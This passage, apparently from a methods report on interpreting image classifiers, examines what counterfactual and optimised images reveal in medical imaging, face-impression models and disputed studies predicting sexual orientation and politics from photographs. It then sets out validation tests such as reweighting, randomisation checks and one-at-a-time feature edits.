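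Other researchers attribute predictions of race to confounders, which are factors associated with both race and the appearance of the image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos across hospitals. The models predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals. The researchers concluded that the models were recognising known confounders. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about chest X-rays. The ultrasound result is compatible with that of Gichoya and colleagues, whose models did work across hospitals, because the two kinds of image may contain different information.

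### From a classifier to a panel of experts

Predicting race from a list of diagnoses shows what the list contains, not what an image model responds to. For that, someone has to change the images. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did so with StylEx, the system that changes one of a generator's style coordinates at a time. They worked in four steps:

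1. They trained a classifier and tested it on new images, to check that the images contained information about the label.
2. They trained StylEx on the same images, guided by the classifier.
3. A program searched for the style coordinates that most often moved the classifier's predicted probability by more than 0.15.
4. A panel looked at images with each chosen attribute increased and decreased, described the change and suggested why it might help the classifier.

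The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist for each type of image. They examined eight classifiers:

| Images | Predictions, with AUC |
|---|---|
| Retina | Sex 0.94, high blood pressure 0.78, smoking 0.71 |
| Front of the eye | Cataract 0.87, low haemoglobin 0.79, poorly controlled blood sugar 0.70 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality 0.97, Black race 0.96 |

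The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, so that there would be something worth explaining. Several fell short, but those for sex and race were well above that level.

Doctors already knew some of the attributes. The cataract classifier responded to pale spokes in the lens, and the classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to an enlarged heart. These are useful positive controls because they show that the procedure can recover features known to be important, but it may not work as well for a faint texture that nobody has described.

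For sex, the main finding was that making the blood vessels of the choroid, a layer behind the retina, more visible raised the score for "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so the panel suspected something specific to the collection, such as differences between its men and women in short-sightedness or in pigment at the back of the eye. Yet elsewhere the paper presents a link between more pigment and "female" as a possible discovery that adds to existing evidence of sex differences in the choroid. The two results may reflect much the same change, since pigment hides the vessels. Grading the vessels in new patients, and comparing men and women with similar eyesight and pigmentation, would help show whether the finding reflects a real sex difference or only this collection.

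Three reported attributes affected the race classifier's score for "Black". More conspicuous bones raised it, while a larger upper lung and a higher collarbone lowered it. The panel thought the bones might reflect differences in average bone density, but declined to call these differences biological because nutrition, environment or other unmeasured factors could produce them. It classed the other two attributes as likely confounders.

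Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of X-rays to remove information about bone density and still obtained AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96. This can be compatible with the result for bones, because a model may respond to bones when they are clearly visible and still have plenty of other information when they are not. Gichoya and colleagues also warn that some bone may have remained in the capped images.

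### Can experts explain too much?

The collarbone example shows how easily experts can find an explanation. A high collarbone is typical of X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, usually of hospital patients. Since Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, the panel expected a high collarbone to raise the score for "Black", but it lowered the score. The panel then pointed out that White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays in this collection than of the standard ones, which would explain the result.

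That explanation may be correct, and Lang and colleagues say that the attribute needs further investigation. But the panel could explain an effect in either direction, so its explanation is still untested. The same problem applies to its explanation of a pale ring around the cornea. Both the ring and poorly controlled blood sugar become more common with age, yet the ring lowered the classifier's score for poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme, leaving older people who were unusually healthy.

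As a simple precaution, researchers could tell the experts which feature changed and have them write down the direction they expect before seeing the result. They could also ask the experts to explain some randomly chosen coordinates as a control, just as random morphs would have been a useful control in the study of judges.

Experts also make simple mistakes when describing pictures. The paper says in one place that overexposed X-rays raise the "abnormal" score, and in another that underexposed ones do.

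The panel was more convincing when it could draw on another measurement. Thicker eyeliner raised a classifier's score for low haemoglobin, which is common in women of childbearing age. The same classifier had also been trained to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its score for "female". This supports the panel's view that make-up was a proxy for sex. A classifier that also predicted whether an X-ray came from a portable machine could provide similar evidence about the collarbone.

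DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead had their experts work separately, which at least prevents one from persuading the other. They generated counterfactual images for five classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and two dermatologists independently described the differences in a randomised, blinded analysis. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns that dermatologists use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

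Lang and colleagues' experiments support the second of the four claims in this report's opening section, that a model responds to a feature, though each coordinate may change more than one thing. The experiments do not measure how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on bones, collarbones or choroidal vessels.

### Sex in pictures of skin

Gadgil and colleagues studied that question using dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. These images usually show no obvious clue to a person's sex, such as a face or hands. The researchers trained models to predict sex using 45,924 images and tested them on 23,461 from other hospitals and clinics. The average AUC was 0.782.

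The researchers trained a StyleGAN2 generator on pictures of skin to make pairs of counterfactual images. For each pair, a program started from a random list of numbers and followed the classifier's gradient until the probability of "female" was above 0.95 for one picture and below 0.05 for the other. About 60% of the starting points failed to produce a usable pair within ten steps. The researchers collected 1,000 successful pairs, looked for repeated differences and asked a dermatologist to confirm what they saw. They did not count differences that appeared in only one or two pairs, so the procedure favours common features over rare ones, even when the model responds strongly to the rare ones.

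The researchers also sorted real images into visually similar groups and compared the group that the classifier most often labelled male with the one it most often labelled female. Hair was the obvious difference, and GPT-4 also named it when given both groups. They then trained another classifier on images in which hair was equally common in both sexes and repeated the comparison. This time they noticed small stickers that doctors place on the skin to mark a lesion.

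The final list contained age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel. Hair has a plausible physical explanation, since men usually have more body hair. Rulers and stickers more likely reflect how particular clinics take photographs. Age came from the patients' records rather than the pictures, and people over 60 were more often men in both the training and test images.

### Removal via balancing

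To measure how much these signals matter, the researchers used a method they call removal via balancing. It leaves the classifier and the images unchanged, but gives some test images more weight than others, so that the signal no longer predicts sex. If image $i$ has recorded sex $y_i$ and signal $a_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(y_i \mid a_i)}.$$

The probability in the denominator is the chance that a person has that sex given the signal. The researchers estimated it with a simple statistical model. Images with an unusual combination of sex and signal get large weights.

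Suppose that a test set contains 100 images of men, 80 of them with visible hair, and 100 of women, 40 of them with hair. The weights work out as follows:

| Group | Images | Chance of this sex, given the hair | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with hair | 80 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Women with hair | 40 | 1/3 | 3 | 120 |
| Men without hair | 20 | 1/4 | 4 | 80 |
| Women without hair | 60 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 80 |

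After weighting, 60% of each sex has hair, so hair no longer predicts sex. A classifier that responds only to hair has an AUC of $0.5 + (0.8-0.4)/2 = 0.70$ on the original images and 0.5 on the weighted ones.

The share of performance that the signal explains is the fall in AUC divided by the largest possible fall:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\text{AUC} - 0.5}.$$

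In this example it is $0.20/0.20$, or 100%. In the 2024 version of the skin study, hair explained about 37%. The original AUC was 0.782, so the largest possible fall was 0.282. About 37% of that is 0.10, so balancing hair lowered the AUC to roughly 0.68. Balancing all seven signals together explained about 44%, lowering the AUC to about 0.66. In the 2025 version, the total is about 42%.

Supporting the third claim requires this kind of number, because it refers to a particular model's accuracy on real images. Unlike Meister and colleagues' masking tests, it does not depend on a new model, which may use different features from the original. The researchers did find the stickers through a new model, trained after they had balanced hair. But only two test images contained stickers, so stickers could explain almost none of the accuracy on that test set, whatever the original model had learned.

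### What the 44% leaves uncertain

Balancing one signal can also balance others correlated with it. Suppose hairy skin in the example above usually has a coarser texture, so that texture and hair match in 90% of the images of each sex. A classifier that responds only to texture would have an AUC of 0.66. After the researcher balances hair, coarse skin is equally common in both sexes and the AUC falls to 0.5. The method then attributes all of the classifier's performance to hair, although removing the hair from a picture would not change its score.

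Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish two perfectly correlated signals. The 37% is therefore the share associated with hair in these images. Attributing it to the model's use of hair would also require editing the hair out of real photographs and running the model on them.

Errors in measuring a signal usually make its share too small. Gadgil and colleagues labelled 1,000 test images by hand, then trained a classifier for each visible signal to label the rest. These classifiers had AUCs of about 0.95, so some labels were wrong. In the hair example, suppose that a random 10% of the images are mislabelled. After the labels are balanced, hair is still present in 69% of the men's images and 53% of the women's. The sex classifier's AUC therefore falls only to 0.58, and hair's calculated share is 58%, even though the classifier uses only hair.

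These two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the named features may contribute more or less than 44%. Some of the remaining 56% may come from hair that the labelling classifier missed.

The shares of separate signals also may not add up to the total. If redness and rulers often appear in the same photographs, balancing either one removes part of the other's effect, and adding their shares would count that part twice. The difference between 37% and 44% is only what the other six signals add once hair is balanced. Because the weights depend on the test images, the same classifier could have a different share for hair at a clinic that shaves the skin before taking photographs.

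### The part nobody can name

For predicting race from chest X-rays, the 2025 version reports an AUC of about 0.96, of which the named signals explain about 15%. By the same formula, balancing those signals would lower the AUC only to about 0.89, which is still far higher than the AUC for predicting sex from skin images.

Even when the share is low, the remaining signal may still be real and visible in principle. It could consist of many small differences throughout the body, each too slight for a viewer to notice. *Detecting Unforeseen Data Properties with Diffusion Autoencoder Embeddings using Spine MRI data* (Graf, Hunecke and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in scans of 11,186 people. The researchers trained a diffusion model to compress and redraw spine scans without giving it anyone's sex, yet the compressed codes separated into a male and a female group. When they trained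 a classifier to study the people whose codes fell into the wrong group, its heatmaps highlighted the whole spine.

The errors tended to recur in the same people, each of whom had separate scans of the neck, chest and lower back. If errors in the three regions had been independent, about 27 people would have been put in the wrong group for two regions and fewer than one for all three. The actual numbers were 141 and 34. Classifiers trained directly on sex also learned these people more slowly and less accurately than others, and the researchers got the same result with another type of MRI scan. This suggests that the network was responding to a consistent property of people's bodies, perhaps a texture or structure that usually differs between the sexes but sometimes does not. The researchers consulted radiologists, who suggested many hormonal and growth differences that might produce it,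 but none that they could see in the scans.

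## From a model's concept to facts about people

The radiologists had no name for whatever divided the spine scans by sex, but a face model already has a label such as "trustworthy" or "conservative". A face optimised for that label looks like a portrait of the people it describes. To read it that way is to make the last of the four claims about an optimised picture, that the feature is associated with the trait among people. Whether the picture could support that claim depends first on who supplied the label.

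### A face that looks trustworthy

For *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues collected 1,020,000 judgments of 1,004 faces generated by StyleGAN2. Online workers, most of them White Americans, each rated a series of faces on one of 34 attributes, using a slider that ran, for example, from "not trustworthy" to "trustworthy". The researchers did not define the attributes. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute.

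Every generated face comes from a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers could model its average rating $y$ as a weighted sum of them:

$$y = w_0 + w_1z_1 + \dots + w_{512}z_{512}.$$

For most attributes, this model explained between 50% and 80% of the variation in ratings of faces left out of the fitting. It did worse for "typical", "familiar" and "gay". To make a face look more trustworthy, the program changes the face's list from $z$ to $z + \beta w$ and redraws it. A negative $\beta$ makes the face look less trustworthy. This is the simplest form of search in latent space, because the gradient of a weighted sum is $w$ for every face.

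Raising the trustworthiness score changes the gaze, smile and shape of the face, and makes the face more feminine. Raising the "smart" score sometimes adds glasses. Readers are more likely to mistake a gentle jaw for a sign of honesty than to conclude that glasses make people clever. The raters saw only pictures of faces that belonged to no real person, so their ratings could not be checked against anyone's behaviour. Uddenberg told Chicago Booth Review, in *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* (2022), that the models describe what Americans in general think a trustworthy or smart person looks like.

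Claims about how people "in general" judge faces also need some care, because raters agree much less on some traits than on others. In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022), 99 people rated 120 neutral faces. Differences between faces that all raters shared accounted for about 60% of the variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% in ratings of trustworthiness. Averaging can still produce a fairly stable result from such weak agreement. If the shared part is 4%, the average of 30 independent ratings has a reliability of about 0.56, using the earlier formula for the grooming ratings.

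A "trustworthy" face may therefore reflect an average judgement that few individual raters share. The faces in Peterson and colleagues' study varied much more in age and expression, so their raters probably agreed more.

### Why new raters can check an impression

Peterson and colleagues tested their model on about 1,000 new raters in 20 preregistered experiments. Each experiment used one of ten attributes and 50 faces, either generated or taken from photographs of real people. They made three versions of each face: one at the average rating for the attribute, one half a standard deviation below it and one half a standard deviation above. Ratings rose with the level of the attribute in 19 of the 20 experiments. The exception was the experiment that altered how familiar real faces looked.

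Asking new raters to judge altered faces is the right test for impressions, because the label is whatever people say when they look at a face. If the raters judge an altered face to be more trustworthy, the model was right about that face. The test does not show which change they responded to, and Peterson and colleagues say that a rating could depend on a furrowed brow and a wide jaw or on an odd hat and dark lighting.

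Asking new raters to judge altered photographs could not validate a model of character, because altering a man's photograph does not change how honest he is. If a thousand people agree that he looks honest in the altered photograph, researchers have learned only about people's impressions of him. To test a model of honesty, they would need to record how people behave, such as whether they return money they could keep, and then check whether the model's scores for new people's photographs predict that behaviour.

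The same word can name both kinds of label, so the distinction is easy to lose. "Liberal" and "gay" were among the 34 attributes, so a program could use the model to make a face look more liberal, and the result would show what raters expect liberals to look like. A face optimised for a model trained on people's own accounts of their politics could look quite different.

### Models that learned impressions without being asked

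A model can also acquire impressions without being given ratings. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 versions of CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, on Peterson and colleagues' faces. For each face, they measured how much better CLIP matched it to a caption such as "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" than to a caption for the opposite. They then correlated these scores with the human ratings.

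The models matched people most closely on the attributes that people agreed about. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between human agreement and the match with CLIP was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the family of models. Noise in the ratings explains part of this correlation. If half of the variation in an attribute's average ratings is noise, even a perfect copy of the shared impression would correlate with those ratings at only about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Attributes with poor agreement would therefore show weaker matches even if CLIP had learned every attribute equally well.

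The ratings were the same for every model, so noise in them cannot explain the effect of training data. For trustworthiness, the average correlation was −0.06 for models trained on 80 million pictures, 0.04 for those trained on 407 million and 0.36 for those trained on 2.3 billion. For happiness, it was already 0.76 at 80 million. Models apparently need many more captions to learn a subtle stereotype than to learn what a smile is. If so, a face optimised for CLIP's concept of "trustworthy" would show something about the people who wrote the captions.

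Chatbots that accept pictures behave similarly. Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, rate 120 faces on 13 traits. Like people's ratings, those from all three models largely reduced to two dimensions, one close to trustworthiness and the other to dominance. The first closely resembled its human counterpart in every world region. The second met the researchers' criteria for dominance, but its overall pattern did not resemble that of any region. The published similarity figures are almost identical for all three models, which is surprising for separate systems and could be an error.

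Asking a chatbot whether an optimised face looks trustworthy adds one more impression. The chatbot may agree with human raters because it learned from people like them.

### Sexual orientation and the dating photographs

Other models predict labels that people supply about themselves, so the fourth claim could at least be true of them. The best-known case is a 2018 study by Wang and Kosinski, who used 35,326 photographs from a dating website and the sexual orientation users had stated there. They passed each photograph through a network trained to recognise individuals and fitted a classifier to the numbers it produced. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight person, the classifier told them apart 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, the figures were 91% and 83%.

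In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang argue that the face itself carries some information about sexual orientation. The recognition network had learned to give the same person similar numbers in different photographs, which should make it insensitive to passing details. The classifier worked about as well on Facebook pictures, and the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. They averaged the faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay or straight. The "gay" average for men had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the straight one, and the "lesbian" average had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average for straight women. They considered this consistent with a theory that links orientation to hormones before birth. They accept that the groups also differed in grooming, but argue that the threat to privacy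 would be serious even if grooming explained everything.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, saw eyeshadow, glasses and beards in the same averages. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, and men attracted to men wore glasses more often than other men. For a pair of women, one lesbian and one straight, guessing from eyeshadow alone was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost equal to the network's 71%.

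This comparison does not show that the network used eyeshadow, because two different sets of clues can give the same accuracy, as with photographs whose background still reveals gender. The survey also covered different people, and a camera does not directly record the answer to "Do you work outdoors?" The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network did better.

Its point about cameras is harder to answer. People who photograph themselves from below appear to have larger chins and smaller foreheads. If a phone is 40 cm from the chin and 45 cm from the forehead, the chin looks 12.5% larger relative to the forehead than it would if both were equally far away, because apparent size is inversely proportional to distance. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower than gay men do, the average of their photographs will show a larger jaw even if the two groups' jaws are the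 same. The camera angle would also affect the outline of the face. The recognition network's numbers contain information about pose too. In a test described by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a classifier using those numbers identified without error which of 576 pictures showed a face turned to the right.

### The replication reproduced the accuracy but not the explanation

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the work with about 20,000 dating photographs from many countries. Orientation was again predictable, with an AUC of 0.78 for men and 0.88 for women when three photographs per person were used. The eyes were the best predictor and the face's outline was among the worst, whereas in the original study the eyes, nose and other parts of the face had predicted orientation no better than the outline. This weakens the case for facial shape, although the people in the two collections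 differed in age and ethnicity.

Leuner's other tests gave mixed evidence. Facial hair was more common among the straight men, at 57% against 44%, but when it was equally common in both groups the AUC for three photographs was still 0.77. The angles of the head, taken one at a time, correlated only weakly with orientation, which counts somewhat against the camera explanation. Three people were each photographed twice, with different make-up, facial hair, glasses or pose, and the main classifier gave both pictures of each person the same label, though six pictures are too few to conclude much from. But a model that received each face as a blurred grid of five by five coloured squares, too coarse to measure a jawline, still reached an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women from a single photograph.

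Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked the photographs until only a thin border of background remained. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, and so did three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. These results show that habits of photography and presentation carry information about orientation on a dating site, but they don't rule out other sources of information or measure how much the 2018 classifier relied on these habits.

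### An average of photographs is not an optimised face

The published faces in this dispute are composites. To make one, a researcher ranks real photographs by their trait score, takes the highest-scoring ones, lines up the eyes, noses and mouths, and averages the pixels. Leuner used the top 150 and the bottom 150. Because no program altered the photographs to raise their scores, a composite can't contain the grain or generator-added details found in optimised inputs.

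However, an average of high-scoring photographs contains everything they have in common, whether or not the model responds to it. The average therefore cannot separate the features the model uses from those that only correlate with them. In the earlier model of stubble and eyebrows, it would mix the two, as the realistic optimum did. An optimised input at least shows a change that affects the score. Averaging also hides how common a feature is, since a faint trace of spectacles could come from a minority of the photographs.

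A composite's meaning also depends on whether the researcher chose the photographs by label or by score. Averaging all the gay men's pictures and all the straight men's pictures separately shows how the two groups, or at least their photographs, differ in that collection, and requires no model. Averaging pictures chosen by score shows how the model ranks them. Leuner's results include a case where the two seem to differ. Traces of glasses are visible on the composite of the men whom the classifier rated most likely to be gay, yet gay and straight men in the collection wore glasses equally often, at 20%. Treating the composite as a portrait of gay men would therefore be misleading even for this collection. However, the counts cover all the men, while Leuner made separate composites for White and Asian men, so a difference within one group is possible.

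An optimised face would not have settled the argument about jaws either. If a program altered a face to raise the "straight" score and the chin grew, a viewer would still not know whether the model had learned to detect larger chins or photos taken with the phone held low, which makes chins look larger.

### Politics under laboratory conditions

The dispute over political orientation began in the same way, with pictures people had chosen themselves. In Kosinski's 2021 study, head angle alone distinguished liberals from conservatives 58% of the time and facial expression 57%. Together with glasses and facial hair, they reached 59%, compared with 73% for the face network on the same Facebook photographs. Kosinski concluded that the network used many other features, but accepted that better measurements of expression, pose and the like might account for all its accuracy. Kosinski told Stanford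 Graduate School of Business (2021) that the work concerned facial images, which include self-presentation and image quality, not the biology of faces. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* likewise argued that researchers still needed to confirm that the face was what mattered in such photographs.

The strongest evidence for stable features comes from Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. They used photographs of 591 people, mostly students, taken under strictly controlled conditions. Participants wore a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved, removed all make-up and pulled back their hair. They sat upright with relaxed faces and looked into a camera at eye level. The researchers also adjusted participants' scores on a political questionnaire for age, gender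 and ethnicity. Facial recognition predictions correlated with the adjusted scores at 0.22, and human raters' predictions at 0.21.

A correlation of 0.22 means that the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in political scores. For a rough comparison with the earlier percentages, one can treat the scale as two equal groups:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

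where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The result is about 62%, against 69% for profile pictures of people matched on age, gender and ethnicity. It would be wrong to credit the whole difference to grooming and pose. The earlier model learned from about a million people rather than 591, and it only had to separate people who had called themselves liberal or conservative, with no centrists between them.

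This result is difficult to explain by selfie angles or eyeshadow. But research assistants recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, so differences in ancestry within either group could still have affected both faces and politics. The model's predictions also correlated weakly, at about 0.13, with the political orientation of 3,401 politicians from three countries. However, those were ordinary profile pictures, in which expressions varied, and the researchers point out that voters on the left and right may prefer candidates with different faces.

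Kosinski and colleagues also report that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. Even if this holds for other people, the correlation doesn't establish the cause, and they describe three explanations that would fit it. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes dominant; genes or upbringing may affect both face and politics; or habits that go with political views, such as diet and smiling, may gradually change the face. Kosinski's summary for PsyPost is fairly close to the critics' position on ordinary photographs. He says that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from choices such as expression and head angle, while the laboratory result suggests that stable features add something.

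### Personality

For personality, Kosinski gives an accuracy of 64% for algorithms and 57% for people, converted from correlations in earlier studies. The labels are usually people's answers to a questionnaire, which is a bigger problem for personality than for orientation or voting. Someone who likes to appear organised may tick "I am always prepared" and also take care over a portrait. The photograph would then predict the answers, even if neither revealed much about how the person behaves. Standardised photographs would remove differences in the care people take over portraits, but correcting for the questionnaire would require a measure of behaviour or reports from people who know the person. Those people have seen the person's face, which may have influenced their reports.

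### What would establish a fact about people

Suppose a program edits a portrait to raise a model's "conservative" score, and the lower face grows. To find out whether conservatives have larger lower faces, a researcher has to measure real people. The political label must come from a source that didn't involve looking at the face, such as a questionnaire or a voting record. Otherwise the result may reflect how observers react to faces, as detention decisions could reflect how judges react to defendants' faces. Whoever measures the face should know neither the person's politics nor the model's score, and the camera should stay at a fixed height and distance.

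The test must also use new people, because a feature that stands out among dozens in one sample will usually look stronger there than it is elsewhere. A study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1 at the usual level of significance. Kosinski and colleagues found the larger lower faces in the same laboratory sample they had used to fit their model, so this finding still needs to be tested on new people.

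The composites suggested a link between eyeshadow and sexual orientation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then asked thousands of other people about their make-up and orientation, without using faces or a classifier. The answers gave some evidence that the link exists among people, though they were self-reports from online workers. The same survey found that 10% of lesbians and 5% of straight women were taller than 5 feet 9 inches. But given one woman from each group, guessing that the taller was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, so a feature can be associated with a trait and still be almost useless for predicting it.

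## What validation each claim needs

Claims about a classifier need different tests from the eyeshadow survey, and a result that supports one claim may not support another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this argument about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. The lowest rung is observation, which shows that two things go together. The next is intervention, which shows that changing one thing changes another. The top rung concerns a single case, such as whether a particular man's portrait would have scored lower without his stubble. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one, so finding that stubble goes with high scores does not justify writing that stubble raises the score.

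The top rung is easier to reach than it sounds for an image classifier, because a researcher can edit the stubble out of the man's portrait and run the classifier again. However, the edit may have changed more than the stubble.

The table matches tests to the four claims that people make about an optimised picture. Its last row concerns the method itself.

| Claim | Test | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
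|---|---|---|---|
| This image raises the score | Score the saved file; repeat with other starting faces, generators and training runs | The result is not an accident of one search | Every repeat may contain the same correlations |
| | Repeat with random weights, shuffled labels and random latent directions | The change depends on what the model learned | A correlate can pass as easily as a used feature |
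| The model responds to the feature | Measure the feature in new photographs | The feature goes with high scores | The model may respond to something else |
| | Edit the feature alone | The edit changes the score in those photographs | The edit may also change other features |
| | Run images for which two explanations predict different scores | At least one explanation is wrong | Both may be wrong |
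| A share of accuracy depends on the feature | Balance the feature across the test set; erase it from the photographs | How far accuracy falls on that test set | The share may include correlates, and it varies with the test set |
| The feature goes with the trait among people | Measure new people whose labels come from another source | The association holds in that population | It may be too weak to matter |
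| The method can find such features | Plant a known rule in a model and look for it | The method finds rules of that kind and strength | Learned rules may be harder to find |

### Repeats and random controls

Stubble on one optimised face could come from the starting face, the generator or an accident of training. Repeating the search from a few hundred starting faces shows how often a feature appears, such as stubble on 70% of the results. Repeating it with a generator trained on a different collection helps to expose features that the first generator added because they were common in its training photographs. But if both generators learned from celebrity portraits, both may thicken eyebrows even though the classifier ignores them.

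The rate also needs a baseline, because moving faces along random directions in latent space changes their appearance for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If stubble appears on 30% of those faces too, the 70% can't all be due to the classifier.

The score itself is a poor basis for this comparison. Suppose that the latent list has 512 numbers and that the score changes in a straight line near the starting face, with slopes $g$. A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the score by $\lVert g\rVert$, while a random step of the same length typically changes it by

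$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.044\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

The optimised step therefore has about 23 times the effect of a random one, but the same would be true of an untrained model. The useful comparison is between the features that viewers see after each kind of step. The random steps should change the pictures about as much as the optimised ones do, because a face that has barely changed won't show new features such as stubble.

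*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a related control for heatmaps. Researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compare the explanations before and after. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not describe what the network learned. Researchers can also train the network on shuffled labels. For a gender classifier, this would mean randomly reassigning the annotators' answers among the photographs, training a new model and making the same morphs with it.

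*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both checks as necessary but not sufficient, and the invented stubble model from "The features a model uses and the features that accompany them" shows why. With weights $(1, 0)$, its realistic optimum had stubble of 1 and eyebrow thickness of 0.8, although the model ignores eyebrows. With random weights such as $(0.3, -1)$, the same calculation gives stubble of $-0.5$ and eyebrow thickness of $-0.76$. The face changes completely, so the method passes the randomisation check, but the thick eyebrows in the original picture still wrongly suggest that the model uses them.

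### Stable explanations can still be wrong

Repeating the training is a good way to test whether a result depends on one run, but agreement between runs does not show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model responds to. In the earlier example, where stubble and eyebrow thickness always varied together, models that used different features had the same realistic optimum. Repeated runs could therefore produce the same picture even if some of the models did not use a feature shown in it.

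Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, measured stability and faithfulness separately in models that predict age from brain scans. The inputs were not photographs but grids of numbers showing how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. An explanation took the form "strengthening this connection raises the predicted age". The researchers calculated two scores for each type of model:

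- Confirmation is the share of explanations that reappeared in scans of new people, with the connection again among the most important 5% and the effect in the same direction.
- Faithfulness is how often the predicted age moved in the stated direction when they changed that connection by 0.02 up and down and left the others alone.

XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored 1.00 for confirmation but 0.13 for faithfulness. A random forest, which averages decision trees, scored 0.99 and 0.34. The same explanations recurred consistently, but small changes to the inputs rarely had the effect they described.

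Part of that gap probably comes from the test. A decision tree changes its prediction in jumps, so a change of 0.02 often crosses no threshold, and the faithfulness score counts an unchanged prediction as a failure. The tree models might have scored better with larger changes. The same problem could arise with faces if an edit adds too little stubble to change the prediction.

The basic neural network had the opposite pattern, with 0.41 for confirmation and 0.84 for faithfulness. Different training runs may produce models that rely on different connections, so an explanation that is right about one model may be wrong about another. Someone auditing a company's classifier needs an explanation that is right about that classifier, even if other runs would have learned something different.

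Repeating runs is still worthwhile. In a comparison on their final model, Qiao and colleagues found that explanations from a single run scored 0.11 for confirmation and 0.61 for faithfulness. Combining five runs and requiring at least four to agree on the direction raised the scores to 0.45 and 0.77. Testing each explanation with small changes to the input, and discarding those that failed, raised them to 0.65 and 0.85.

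### Changing one feature at a time

Before editing any images, a researcher can check whether stubble is related to the score in ordinary photographs. These photographs should not have been used to train the classifier or to choose the word "stubble", and the people rating the stubble should not know the scores.

A program could do the rating, but it might measure features that accompany stubble rather than stubble itself. In an object-recognition study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, detectors trained without any examples of a concept did almost as well as normal ones. The researchers add that people who train a detector for a chosen concept may too readily assume that it has learned that concept. One remedy is to test the program on faces that have one feature without the other, such as clean-shaven men with thick eyebrows.

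The decisive test is to edit the features separately. Suppose that a researcher takes photographs of clean-shaven people with average eyebrows and makes three edited copies of each, so that every person appears with all four combinations. These average scores for "male" are invented:

| | Average eyebrows | Thick eyebrows |
|---|---|---|
| No stubble | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Stubble | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The effect of each feature is the average change when that feature alone changes:

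$$\text{stubble} = \frac{(0.60-0.20)+(0.62-0.22)}{2} = 0.40, \qquad \text{eyebrows} = \frac{(0.22-0.20)+(0.62-0.60)}{2} = 0.02 .$$

Unedited photographs could make thick eyebrows seem to matter much more. Suppose that 40% of people have both thick eyebrows and stubble, 40% have neither, 10% have only thick eyebrows and 10% have only stubble, and that each group has the same average score as in the table. People with thick eyebrows would then score 0.54 on average and everyone else 0.28. This difference of 0.26 is 13 times the effect of editing the eyebrows, and nearly all of it comes from stubble.

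The test needs all four combinations of thick eyebrows and stubble because features can work together, as lip colour and eye make-up did in the age classifier that Kazimi and colleagues studied. If faces with both thick eyebrows and stubble had scored 0.95 instead of 0.62, thick eyebrows would have added 0.02 to the score of a clean-shaven face and 0.35 to the score of a face with stubble, so the average effect of about 0.19 would have been wrong for both.

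Probabilities can also hide effects near the top of the scale. In the table, stubble raises the average score from 0.20 to 0.60, a change of 1.79 in the logit. The same logit change would raise a face that already scores 0.98 to only about 0.997. A researcher who tested only very masculine faces might conclude that the model ignores stubble, so it is safer to record the logits too.

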